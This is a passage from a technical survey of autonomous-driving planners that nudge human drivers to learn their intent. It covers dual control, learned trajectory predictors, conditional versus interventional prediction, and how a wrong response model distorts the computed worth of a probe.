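Ten people then drove against each planner three times in a simulator. The probing planner incurred higher costs in the first few steps and recovered them later. Both planners that inferred the driver's type were safer than the leader-follower planner. The robot classified about 60% of participants as level 1, and β = 0.8 fitted most of them best. But the study did not independently measure how deeply they reasoned, and a careful driver who never thinks about the robot's reasoning could also look like level 1. Dai,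 Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, applied a related planner to lane changes in a realistic driving simulator, where it ran in real time.

### Hu and Fisac's planner: four assumptions about the robot

The implicit dual controller of Hu and Fisac can combine several of these ideas in one response model. In their intersection example, the hidden state has a discrete part M, which is the assumption the person makes about the robot:

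- **Nash:** the robot will play its part in a feedback Nash equilibrium.
- **Protected:** the robot will do whatever is worst for the person.
- **Wishful:** the robot will do whatever is best for the person.
- **Oblivious:** the person ignores the robot altogether.

The continuous part, θ, describes how cooperative the person is. It gives the weights in a blend of two policies, a cooperative one that also serves the robot's objective and a non-cooperative one that doesn't.

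In the merge, a protected driver yields, wishful and oblivious drivers go, and a Nash driver follows the equilibrium. A robot that considers all four equally likely has 2 bits of uncertainty. If drivers follow their assumptions exactly, a small nudge gives the robot 1 bit of information when the Nash driver yields and 0.81 bits when the Nash driver goes. In neither case can the robot tell wishful drivers from oblivious ones. To tell them apart, it would have to intrude so far that even its most accommodating next move could not clear the gap. The wishful driver would then brake but the oblivious driver would not, so this probe is most dangerous with the oblivious drivers it is meant to detect.

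### The belief update, with a correction

For each assumption M, the planner holds a Gaussian belief over θ with mean μ and covariance Σ. Under the Laplace approximation, the person's average action is linear in θ. Let y be the part of the observed motion that the robot's own action and the known dynamics do not explain. Then:

y = Aθ + noise, where A = B_H · U(x, u_R)

The columns of U are the best actions under each basic policy, and B_H translates the person's actions into changes of state. With S as the covariance of the noise, the standard update is:

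Σ_new⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + Aᵀ S⁻¹ A

μ_new = μ + Σ_new Aᵀ S⁻¹ (y − Aμ)

This is called the information form because the inverse covariance measures how much the robot knows, and each observation adds to it. The covariance equation printed in the 2022 paper adds the inverse of AᵀS⁻¹A to Σ, which would make the robot less certain after every observation. For a single unknown weight with a prior variance of 5, the value Hu and Fisac use, and with A = 2 and S = 1, the information form correctly lowers the variance to 1 / (0.2 + 4) = 0.24, whereas the printed equation raises it to 5.25. The paper's theorem that the planner has a dual control effect still holds after the correction, because it requires only that the new covariance depend on the robot's action.

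A good probe creates a situation in which the cooperative and non-cooperative policies prescribe different actions. If they prescribe the same action, the columns of A are equal and the robot learns only the sum of the two weights. Because S also depends on θ, Hu and Fisac fix θ at a recent estimate when they compute the noise.

The robot then multiplies the probability of each assumption M by the likelihood of the observed motion under M. Finally, it uses a transition model to move a little probability from each assumption to the others, since people can change their minds.

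### The scenario tree

Each node of the planner's scenario tree holds a physical state, a belief and one robot action. The branches represent sampled values of M, θ and the noise. The objective is the sum of the robot's costs at all nodes, each weighted by the probability of reaching that node.

Most planners of this type fix their samples before they optimise. Hu and Fisac draw standard Gaussian samples in advance, then shift and scale them to match the belief at each node. If the optimiser tries a stronger nudge, the predicted reactions, updated beliefs and branch probabilities all change with it. The optimiser can therefore find nudges whose benefits come later.

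Hu and Fisac call the early, branching steps dual control steps and the later ones exploitation steps. Their illustration has two dual control steps followed by four exploitation steps. With four samples per node, this gives 16 branches, while branching at all six steps would give 4,096. However, the planner cannot account for the benefit of a probe whose result arrives after the branching stops.

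### The simulations

Hu and Fisac compared their implicit planner with the explicit planner, which has an information bonus, and with three planners that do not probe. All five inferred the hidden state in the same way. Hu and Fisac varied each planner's settings, such as the weight on avoiding collisions, and ran 100 trials per setting with random starting positions, disturbances and changes in the hidden state. The implicit planner offered the best trade-off between cost and collisions. Its collision rate stayed below 15% even at the least cautious setting, which is low compared with the other planners but far too high for a road. The rate is that high partly because the planners penalised collisions instead of ruling them out.

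In one trial, the human driver switched lane preference after six seconds. The implicit planner avoided a crash because it had approached along the centre of the road, which revealed the driver's preference and left room to escape. The planners that did not probe all collided. In another trial, the implicit planner overtook the human driver in six seconds, while the strategy-alignment method of Peters and colleagues stayed stuck behind the driver, who would have made room, because it never tested how the driver would respond.

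| Planner | Probes? | Solving time, one person | Solving time, three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | Yes | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
| Information bonus | Yes | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Scenario tree without learning | No | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
| Certainty equivalence | No | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
| Strategy alignment | No | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

Only the scenario tree without learning could plan within the simulation's 0.2-second steps, and only with one person in the scene. The implicit planner takes about half a second to find one action, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 12 metres.

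The trials don't test whether real people behave like Nash, protected, wishful or oblivious players, because the simulated people came from the same game solver as the planner's response model. An extended version by Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, adds hardware experiments on one-tenth-scale vehicles and a safety filter that can override the planner.

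### Work from 2025 and 2026

Active learning of another player's objectives is still rare in dynamic games. Palafox and colleagues observe that most research on games with uncertain players looks for the best decision under a fixed uncertainty rather than trying to reduce it. They propose a general information cost that treats the other player's parameters as unknown parts of the dynamics. For each future step, it measures how much less unpredictable the next observation would be if the robot had its updated belief as well as the history. The sum over the horizon is the directed information, in which later beliefs cannot explain earlier observations. The usual mutual-information bonus is a special case. The cost works with any belief updater and any planner, provided that the dynamics are Markov with additive noise. It is still an information bonus, so the designer has to choose its weight.

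Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by keeping the robot as leader while it learns a noisy follower's costs. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) covers learning in both directions during a lane change. The car chooses actions that make the other driver's response informative about their preferences, while also accounting for what its actions lead that driver to believe.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a simpler game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes make a move they did not intend. The learning agent is given the rate of these errors, which helps it separate unintended moves from deliberate ones. It chooses moves that help reveal how its opponent reacts to cooperation and betrayal. A driving robot would have to estimate the error rate as well as the person's reactions, with far fewer rounds of interaction.

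Another way to handle the uncertainty is to make the plan less sensitive to it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) defines an equilibrium that protects each party against deviations in the others' behaviour, with Nash play at one extreme and worst-case control at the other. Under standard conditions the equilibrium is unique, so the solver does not have to choose arbitrarily between several. Drivers at a real merge may still follow different conventions, and a robot that computes only one equilibrium has no hypothesis for the other conventions.

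## Learned trajectory predictors

The reward, game and policy-bank models start from a designer's list of what a driver might want or do. If drivers respond to something missing from the list, fitting the model to data can't add it. Engineers can instead train a neural network on traffic recordings to forecast where each car will go, without specifying drivers' goals.

### Training on recorded traffic

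Each training example pairs a scene x, which includes the road layout and everyone's recent motion, with the trajectory y that one car then followed. The network takes x and outputs a probability distribution over y. Training adjusts its parameters w to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

L(w) = −Σ_i log p_w(y_i | x_i)

If a driver brakes, a network that assigned braking a probability of 0.78 incurs a loss of 0.25, and one that assigned it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the log. If drivers braked in 78% of a set of scenes that the network cannot distinguish, its best prediction for those scenes is 0.78.

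A driver at a merge may brake or hold speed, and the average of the two trajectories matches neither. Many predictors therefore output several trajectories with a probability for each. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained such a network on 1.9 billion vehicle examples from 18 years' worth of continuous driving data. It outputs 287 candidate trajectories per car, each with a Gaussian around every point. In each example, only the candidate that ends nearest the recorded endpoint contributes to the loss, so different candidates come to represent different manoeuvres.

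Other predictors build a trajectory step by step. SMART, a 2024 model that several recent planners use, divides motion into short segments called tokens and predicts the next token for every car n from all the earlier ones:

p(y | x) = Π_t Π_n p(y_t^n | y_{<t}, x)

During training, which uses a method called teacher forcing, the network always receives the recorded tokens as its history, even where it would have predicted something else. To make a forecast, the software draws a token for each car, adds it to the history and repeats. Each run gives one possible future, and the share of runs in which the driver brakes estimates the probability of braking. With 20 runs and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error of this estimate is about 11 percentage points. Errors can also build up during a forecast because later steps rely on tokens the network generated.

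### Adding the robot's plan

An ego-conditioned predictor also takes as input a candidate trajectory for the robot's own car, the "ego" vehicle. During training, Tolstaya and colleagues picked a random car in each scene and gave the network that car's recorded future trajectory in 95% of examples. This input reduced the position error for the other cars by 10%. On Argoverse, a public benchmark, the improvement was only 0.8%.

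SMART can condition its forecasts on the robot's plan without retraining. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2026) describes a planner that overwrites the ego's token after each step with the corresponding piece of a candidate plan, so the other cars' next tokens respond to that plan. As in a leader-follower model, the robot commits and the others adapt. The planner starts from five candidates, called anchors, that differ in lane and speed. It gets a forecast for each anchor and refines the plan against that forecast, with a penalty for straying too far from the original anchor.

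Without the penalty, the car made more progress on a set of difficult scenarios, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points. The optimiser had moved the plan away from the trajectory for which the forecast was valid. Replacing the conditioned forecast with one that ignored the robot's plan lowered the overall score from 89.1 to 84.7 on 30 lane changes, but made almost no difference on the difficult scenarios.

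Distelzweig and colleagues assume that people react to the intent behind a trajectory, so their procedure uses one forecast for all small variations on an anchor. If the refinement adds a half-metre nudge to a lane-keeping anchor, the predicted driver reacts as if the robot had stayed in the centre of its lane. A probing planner therefore needs a separate forecast for every nudge it considers.

The forecast also has no output for θ. It gives the probability that a driver brakes after a nudge, but not the separate probabilities for attentive and distracted drivers that the planner needs for Bayes' rule. The network may infer attentiveness from the driver's recent motion, but the planner cannot access that estimate directly.

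### Observing a nudge and making one

Suppose attentive and distracted drivers are equally common. The human drivers in the log nudge with probability 0.8 beside an attentive driver and 0.2 beside a distracted one, perhaps because they can see who is looking at the road. Attentive drivers brake after a nudge with probability 0.9, and distracted drivers with probability 0.3. Since 80% of the logged nudges are beside attentive drivers, the logged braking rate after a nudge is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

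A robot that cannot see who is attentive and nudges everyone gets a different rate, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The first number is a conditional probability and the second an interventional one, which the notation of causal inference marks with "do":

P(u_H | u_R) = Σ_θ P(u_H | u_R, θ) · P(θ | u_R)

P(u_H | do(u_R)) = Σ_θ P(u_H | u_R, θ) · P(θ)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. Conditioning treats the nudge as evidence about the driver, which is right when a human who could see the driver chose to nudge, but wrong when the robot chose to nudge without that knowledge. A network trained by likelihood on this log, with no other information about attentiveness, learns 0.78.

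| | Conditioning on the nudge | Forcing the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Belief in "attentive" before the reaction | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Belief after braking | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Belief after holding speed | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Entropy before the reaction (bits) | 0.72 | 1 |
| Average entropy after the reaction (bits) | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Conditioning lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.72 bits before the driver has done anything. A planner that compares the starting entropy with the final one therefore calculates a gain of 0.49 bits from the nudge, although the true gain is 0.30. The error can also make the robot merge right after the nudge, without waiting for the driver's reaction. With the earlier rewards of +10 for merging beside an attentive driver and −20 beside a distracted one, a belief of 0.8 that the driver is attentive gives an immediate merge an expected reward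 of 4, when the true value is −5.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion and gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings every opened box contains a prize. A model trained on these recordings will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the real chance is one half.

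The error grows when the robot's past actions stay in the history. If human drivers decide independently each time whether to nudge, two nudges by the robot raise the model's implied probability that the other driver is attentive to 0.94 before the model takes any reaction into account. Real driving logs contain many such hidden causes. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars slowing side by side because a traffic light has changed. Their predictor cannot distinguish this from one car causing the other to slow, so it could wrongly predict that a robot's braking will slow the car beside it.

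*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) explains that conditional and interventional probabilities are equal when the model observes the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. In the example, both would be 0.60 if human drivers nudged attentive and distracted drivers equally often. They would also be equal if the network's input included where the driver was looking and that determined whether the driver was attentive. Once θ is known, the probability of braking is 0.9 or 0.3 under either definition.

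A designer can correct for the link between nudging and attentiveness in the log in two ways. One is to label the hidden state in the log, learn a separate reaction for each type of driver, and weight the reactions by the robot's belief about the driver's type. The other is to collect data in which the car nudges at random times, which breaks the link. Either way, the data must include enough nudges of each kind.

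### Forecasts that use the robot's later moves

Conditioning a predictor on a whole trajectory adds a second error. Suppose human drivers who nudge complete the merge only if the other driver brakes. The other driver then braked in every logged "nudge, then merge" trajectory, so a predictor given that whole trajectory will forecast braking with certainty. But if a robot carries out the same trajectory whether or not the other driver brakes, still only 60% of drivers will brake.

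Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed the danger of conditioning a forecast on the robot's plan by simulating two cars approaching a crossing point. Both cars were 15 metres away, the human's travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, and the robot planned to accelerate hard. Conditional on that plan, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield, and some trials ended in a collision. Drivers who did yield began slowing much later than in the conditional forecast.

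In a correct forecast, a person's motion over the next two seconds does not depend on what the robot does after that, unless the person knows the robot's plan. Designers can check for this property. Tang and colleagues divided the robot's six-second trajectory into three equal parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. A part's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. For an interventional predictor, the last two parts should contribute nothing.

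Trajectron++ is a predictor that can take the robot's future trajectory as input. In tests on the nuScenes driving dataset, about 40% of the improvement in predicted position at two seconds came from robot motion after that time. This happened because part of the network summarised the robot's whole trajectory and passed the summary to the forecast for every time step. Blocking that connection reduced the average contribution of the later motion to zero.

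| Trajectron++ version | Average position error | Final position error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the robot's future | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| With the robot's future | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| With the look-ahead connection blocked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

Lower is better in every column. The two versions that use the robot's future predict positions about equally well, but the one that looks ahead has the better likelihood. Anyone choosing a predictor by likelihood on recorded data would therefore pick the one less suitable for planning. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks exclude models that fail the Shapley test before comparing accuracy.

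Passing the test does not rule out hidden causes. In the nudging example, the nudge comes before the braking, so a predictor that learned 0.78 would pass. Overwriting SMART's ego tokens has the same limitation, because the probability of braking after a nudge token is still the one the network learned from the log. Distelzweig and colleagues call this overwriting exact conditioning, but it is closer to an intervention. Exact conditioning would also give more weight to futures in which a human would probably have chosen the robot's later moves. Overwriting skips that reweighting, which removes the look-ahead.

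### A planner that samples its own plans and other drivers' futures

The most direct way to use an ego-conditioned predictor is to try many plans and see how the predicted traffic responds. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, combine a small version of SMART with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planning method based on random sampling. At each time step, the planner:

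1. adds random noise to its previous plan to create many candidate control sequences, and computes the robot's trajectory for each;
2. groups similar candidates and uses SMART to generate several futures for the surrounding cars, given one representative trajectory from each group;
3. puts a Gaussian around each predicted position, estimates the probability of a collision and adds a penalty for it, with a further penalty above a fixed threshold;
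4. adds penalties for leaving the desired path or speed, which gives each candidate i a total cost S_i;
5. averages the control sequences with weights proportional to exp(−(S_i − S_min)/τ), carries out the first action and starts again.

The temperature τ sets how strongly the best-scoring candidates dominate. SMART draws only from the most likely tokens at each step, so its forecast can miss a rare reaction, such as a driver accelerating to close the gap.

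Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator, against four variants built from the same predictor and control method:

| Forecast used by the planner | Lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignores the robot's plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Uses only the previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
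| One future per car | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several futures with fixed weights | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

The full planner did best in every column, but the samples are small. The researchers report 20 runs per scenario, yet success rates of 37.5% and 56.25% are impossible with 20 runs. Those rates would fit 16 runs, in which case the full planner completed 12 merges and the fixed-weight version nine. The largest gap between these two was in left turns, where the full planner deadlocked once in 20 runs and the fixed-weight version six times, and even that gap has about a 9% probability of arising by chance. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

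The simulated drivers follow MR-IDM, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that also reacts to merging cars, with settings that range from cooperative to uncooperative. This model differs from the planner's, but the test still does not show how people would react to the robot.

### Does this planner probe?

Mustafa and colleagues write that their planner actively reduces uncertainty without an explicit belief or an exploration bonus, because each candidate plan produces a different forecast. If a driver might either yield or keep going, the predicted positions cover more of the road, which raises the estimated collision risk. An assertive move that makes the driver clearly yield narrows the forecast and lowers the estimated risk, so minimising cost favours moves that make the driver's behaviour easier to predict.

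They also show that the predicted probabilities of yielding and proceeding settle much sooner when the forecast takes the robot's plan into account. When the driver was uncooperative, "proceed" quickly became the most likely prediction, and the risk penalty steered the robot toward safer manoeuvres. The planner can use a driver's reaction because each new observation enters the history for the next forecast.

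However, each candidate is a fixed trajectory scored by its average cost over the predicted futures, so, as with the fixed sequences discussed earlier, the score gives no value to observing a driver's reaction. The planner may choose to nudge because the predicted effect is that drivers yield, but it will not accept a higher expected cost to learn whether a particular driver tends to yield.

Low predicted spread is also a poor substitute for knowledge of θ. Suppose the robot cuts in so sharply that 99% of attentive drivers and 99% of distracted drivers brake. The reaction is almost certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but observing it gives no information about which kind of driver the robot has met. Now suppose a gentler nudge makes 90% of attentive drivers and 10% of distracted drivers brake. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the reaction has an entropy of 1 bit, and observing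 it yields 0.53 bits about θ. A planner that favors concentrated forecasts will tend to avoid the gentler nudge, even though it is more informative about θ.

Part of the predicted fall in uncertainty comes from how the sampled futures are weighted. SMART already generates likely futures more often than unlikely ones, so giving every sample equal weight would account for their probabilities. Mustafa and colleagues also weight each sample by its probability, which counts that probability twice. If 60% of sampled drivers brake, weighting the samples by 0.6 and 0.4 raises the predicted share that brake to 69%. The effect grows with each step because the weights multiply. If two futures have token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at every step, the likelier one has 96% of the weight after eight steps, although the robot has observed nothing new.

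The variant with fixed weights removes this change over time, so comparing it with the full planner tests the effect of reweighting, not whether the planner learns a driver's type. The plots of yielding probabilities are similarly ambiguous because conditioning on an assertive plan can raise the predicted chance of yielding before the driver reacts, as it did in the table of nudges.

Planners that keep an explicit belief and let later actions depend on it can deliberately probe other drivers. In a simulated ramp merge in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car accelerates briefly after 0.6 seconds, infers that the other driver is cautious when they yield, and merges ahead. Planners that did not seek information merged behind. A version that switches between planners used the probing one for only 8.6% of the manoeuvre. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer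 Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a similar acceleration, which temporarily worsens the car's tracking of its target but reveals whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. Each example is a single episode chosen to illustrate the behaviour, so neither shows how often probing helps.

### Explicit intents and a limit on tail risk

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, keep several possible behaviours, as Mustafa and colleagues do, but organise them around an explicit hidden state, the driver's intent. The robot assigns a probability π_i to each intent, such as yielding or merging aggressively. Within each intent, it assigns weights w_ik to modes, which are different ways of carrying out that intent. For example, a yielding driver might slow gradually or brake suddenly.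 The designer specifies a Gaussian for each mode in advance.

Each observation updates both the belief over intents and the weights on the behaviors within each intent. Suppose yielding and cruising are equally likely, and 70% of yielding drivers slow gradually while 30% brake suddenly. The robot observes a speed with likelihood 0.1 under gradual slowing, 0.9 under sudden braking and 0.02 under cruising. The likelihood under yielding is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, so the belief in yielding rises from 0.5 to 0.94. Within yielding, the weight on sudden braking rises from 0.3 to 0.79.

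The robot then chooses its action by combining an entropy term with a term that pulls its own motion toward a target for the mode. This is explicit dual control, with a weight of 0.5 on entropy. Before implementing it, a designer has to resolve several problems in the printed equations:

- The entropy term has the wrong sign. The robot minimises minus the expected entropy, which would make it seek uncertainty.
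- The likelihood of an observation depends on the intent and mode but not on the robot's action. Unless the observations are measured relative to the robot, every action has the same expected information gain.
- The entropy formula counts uncertainty about modes in full even for intents the robot has ruled out. With three intents and three equally likely modes in each, a robot that knows the intent has 1.6 bits of uncertainty left, but the formula gives 4.8.

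The algorithm also computes a separate control for each mode and adds the controls together, weighted by its belief in each mode. If one mode calls for accelerating at 2 m/s² to merge ahead and an equally likely mode calls for braking at 2 m/s² to merge behind, the two controls cancel and the robot holds its speed.

The risk limit uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. The planner simulates 100 futures for each mode and requires the average cost of the worst 5% to stay below a threshold. If 95 futures have a cost of 1 and five have a cost of 100, the ordinary average is about 6 but the CVaR is 100. A probe that usually goes well can therefore still exceed the limit. The limit protects only against reactions that appear in the simulated futures.

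In 500 simulated lane merges, the planner succeeded 96% of the time and took 2.0 seconds on average. The next most successful method, which combines probing with multimodal prediction, succeeded 92% of the time and took 5.3 seconds. The information-radius planner of Wang, Lyu and Dolan succeeded 82% of the time and took 6.8 seconds. At an intersection without signals, the new planner succeeded in 94% of runs and the next most successful method in 88%. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the experiments don't include a version of the planner without the probing term, so the source of the improvement is unclear.

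The simulated drivers also suited probing, because Chakravarty and colleagues modelled them as deterministic and reacting "predictably to the ego vehicle's probing". Failures happened mostly in dense, fast traffic, where the robot had little room to probe and sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver. In the merge they illustrate, the robot's estimate of the driver's most likely intent moves from aggressive to neutral to cooperative as the driver responds. They describe this as both revealing and influencing the driver. But the belief update assumes a fixed intent, so it cannot distinguish a driver who was cooperative all along from one the robot persuaded.

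### Learning a driver's parameters during the merge

A planner can also start with a simple model of driving and learn only a few numbers about each driver on the road. Basis-function models write a person's action as a weighted sum of known functions:

u_H = Σ_j θ_j φ_j(x, u_R) + noise

One function might give the braking needed to open a gap, and another the acceleration needed to close it. The weights θ_j describe the particular driver. Hu and Fisac's planner uses this structure, with the Gaussian update described earlier. A 2022 controller by Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues also uses it, and learns the weights with a Kalman filter, the standard method for updating Gaussian beliefs in linear models. The model needs little data per driver, but it can represent only reactions that are combinations of the chosen functions. If a driver swerves and every function describes braking or accelerating,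 the filter will wrongly model the swerve as one of those.

Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, learn the parameters of MR-IDM instead of basis-function weights. Since MR-IDM is nonlinear, they use a particle filter. It starts with many sampled parameter settings θ^j and multiplies the weight of each by how well it predicts the latest motion:

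ω_new^j ∝ ω^j · f(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_R, θ^j)

The planner also predicts how these weights will change under each candidate plan, in order to encourage probing. Knaup and colleagues derive the predicted belief by averaging over future observations, but they omit a normalising constant that depends on the observation. When the constant is included, the average future belief equals the current belief, however informative the probe is.

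In practice, the planner updates the weights as if the robot will observe the average predicted motion. Suppose attentive drivers brake at 3 m/s² and distracted ones don't brake, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² for both types. If the robot gives "attentive" a probability of 0.8, the average predicted braking is 2.4 m/s², and updating on that value raises the probability to 0.98. From an even prior, the average is 1.5 m/s², which fits both types equally well, so the planner predicts that the robot will learn nothing. The rule therefore rewards actions that separate the types only when the robot already considers one type more likely, and the planner then predicts that the robot will become more confident in that type.

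Even so, the method worked well on a one-tenth-scale car, which had to merge between other cars within about 15 metres. In each trial, only one of two traffic cars would make room. Knaup and colleagues ran 12 trials with each of three planners. The full planner and a version with a simpler optimiser, both of which predict changes in the belief, merged every time. A version without those predictions merged in seven of 12 trials (58%). A difference that large between the last two would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

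The full planner needed 4.3 metres on average to merge, compared with 7.1 metres for the version with a simpler optimiser. The full planner's optimiser starts from several earlier solutions, adds noise and gradually refines them, so it can keep considering different manoeuvres. The planner ran ten times a second on a small onboard computer, and all three versions kept a minimum distance of about half a metre from the traffic cars.

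The traffic cars used adaptive cruise control. A human operator increased the cooperative car's following distance if and only if the robot tried to merge in front of it. The operator's reactions did not follow MR-IDM, so the planner worked despite some mismatch between its model and the operator's behaviour. But the operator applied a rule that rewards probing, so the trials do not show how drivers with their own reasons to hold a gap would respond.

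### Why logs contain few deliberate probes

A learned predictor must be trained on examples of people reacting to probes, and ordinary traffic contains few. Tolstaya and colleagues report that interactions of any kind are rare in most driving datasets, and Distelzweig and colleagues note that lane keeping dominates. If one encounter in a thousand includes a nudge, a log of a million encounters has 1,000 nudges and, with the probabilities used earlier, only 200 of them are beside distracted drivers. Because training averages the loss over the whole log, a network can predict reactions to nudges badly and still have a low average loss.

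The nudges in driving logs are mostly attempts to merge. A robot's probe may stop halfway, wait for a reaction and then withdraw. A human driver who has already seen the other person look up has little use for this sequence. The logs also record only what happened after the action the driver took. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the response to an action nobody took is unobserved, so predicting it requires causal assumptions or evidence from simulations and experiments.

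A planner can make the shortage worse by searching for actions with unusually favourable predicted reactions, because some of those predictions will be wrong. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how likely a human would be to drive the candidate trajectory before trusting the forecast for it. Tang and colleagues likewise recommend detecting plans that are unlike the training data. Such a check will often reject deliberate probes because human drivers seldom make them. A designer who wants to use those probes has to collect reactions to them on a test track or in a simulator with human drivers.

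## How a wrong model distorts the computed worth of a probe

A planner uses its response model to choose a probe, then uses it again to interpret the reaction. If the model is wrong, the same error affects both steps, so the robot cannot detect it from its own calculations.

The driver in the earlier example is attentive or distracted, each with probability one half. The planner uses β = 1, so its model predicts that attentive drivers brake at 88% of nudges and distracted drivers at 12%. Real drivers are noisier, with β = 0.25, and brake at 62% of nudges when attentive and 38% when distracted. The planner still computes an information gain of 0.47 bits and a worth of 3.2.

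When the driver brakes, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.88, and the robot merges. The correct belief is 0.62, and merging at that belief has an expected reward of −1.3. The driver brakes half the time, so the nudge loses 0.66 on average, plus any penalty for the nudge itself. About one nudge in five ends with the robot merging beside a distracted driver.

The belief also gets worse on average if it is scored by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true state. If the driver is attentive, braking raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.88, a gain of 0.82 bits, and holding speed lowers it to 0.12, a loss of 2.07 bits. At the true frequencies, the average change is 0.622 × 0.817 − 0.378 × 2.069 = −0.27 bits, and it is the same for a distracted driver. Yet the entropy of the robot's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.53 after every nudge, as the planner predicted,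 so an engineer who monitored only the entropy would conclude that the probe was working.

With the true β still at 0.25, other assumed values give these results:

| Assumed β | Computed gain (bits) | Realised gain (bits) | Computed worth | Realised worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.0 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.27 | 3.2 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −1.20 | 4.7 | −0.66 |

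As the assumed β rises, the nudge's computed worth increases and the nudge misleads the robot more. The loss of reward stays at 0.66 because the robot makes the same decisions in all three rows. For assumed values between about 0.35 and 0.51, the nudge improves the belief on average but still loses reward, because the robot learns a little and then merges based on what it learned.

In the opposite case, the planner assumes 0.25 when the true value is 1. It computes a worth of zero for nudging, so it never nudges and forgoes 3.2. It also never collects the reactions that would show that drivers are more consistent than it assumes.

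### The realised information gain

The change in the log-probability of the true state has a general formula. Write p for the true probabilities of the reactions and q for the model's, leaving out x and u_R, which stay fixed. The realised gain is the average of log₂ [b′(θ) / b(θ)], with θ drawn from the robot's belief b and the reaction drawn from p. Because the robot updates with its model, Bayes' rule gives

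b′(θ) / b(θ) = q(u_H | θ) / q(u_H)

where q(u_H) is the model's overall probability of the reaction, averaged over θ. The logarithm of this ratio splits into three parts:

log [q(u_H | θ) / q(u_H)] = log [p(u_H | θ) / p(u_H)] − log [p(u_H | θ) / q(u_H | θ)] + log [p(u_H) / q(u_H)]

Averaging each part gives the identity:

realised gain = I_p − Σ_θ b(θ) · D(p(· | θ) ‖ q(· | θ)) + D(p ‖ q)

I_p is the true mutual information, the gain a robot with the correct model would get. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ (p/q) over reactions drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

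In the example, I_p is 0.044 bits. The true response diverges from the modelled one by 0.316 bits for each type of driver. Overall, drivers brake half the time both in reality and in the model, so D(p ‖ q) is zero. The realised gain is 0.044 − 0.316 + 0 = −0.272 bits, matching the direct calculation.

The overall divergence is positive in the earlier case of a shared β, where distracted drivers braked at 38% of nudges instead of the predicted 12%. The identity gives 0.21 − 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.10 bits, while the computed gain was 0.47 bits. The identity adds the overall divergence because Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, so if the model misjudges a reaction's probability by the same factor for every type, the factor cancels.

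The overall divergence cannot exceed the average divergence for the individual types, because mixing distributions makes them harder to tell apart. The realised gain therefore never exceeds I_p. If the starting belief is right, a planner with a wrong model learns no more from a reaction, on average, than one with the correct model.

A robot can learn less about a driver from a model that predicts reactions more accurately. Suppose attentive drivers brake in response to 90% of nudges and distracted drivers to 60%. A model that predicts 75% for both types has an average divergence of only 0.09 bits, but the robot gains no information because no reaction changes its belief about the driver's type. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has a higher average divergence, 0.22 bits. Yet because it underestimates braking for both types, most of its error cancels when the robot compares them, and the robot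 gains 0.06 of the available 0.09 bits.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define essentially this quantity as the expected generalised information gain and note that it can be negative. The ordinary expected information gain is never negative, so a designer cannot use a threshold on it to detect that a probe will mislead the robot. However, computing the realised gain requires p, which the designer does not have.

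### What happens when the robot repeats the probe

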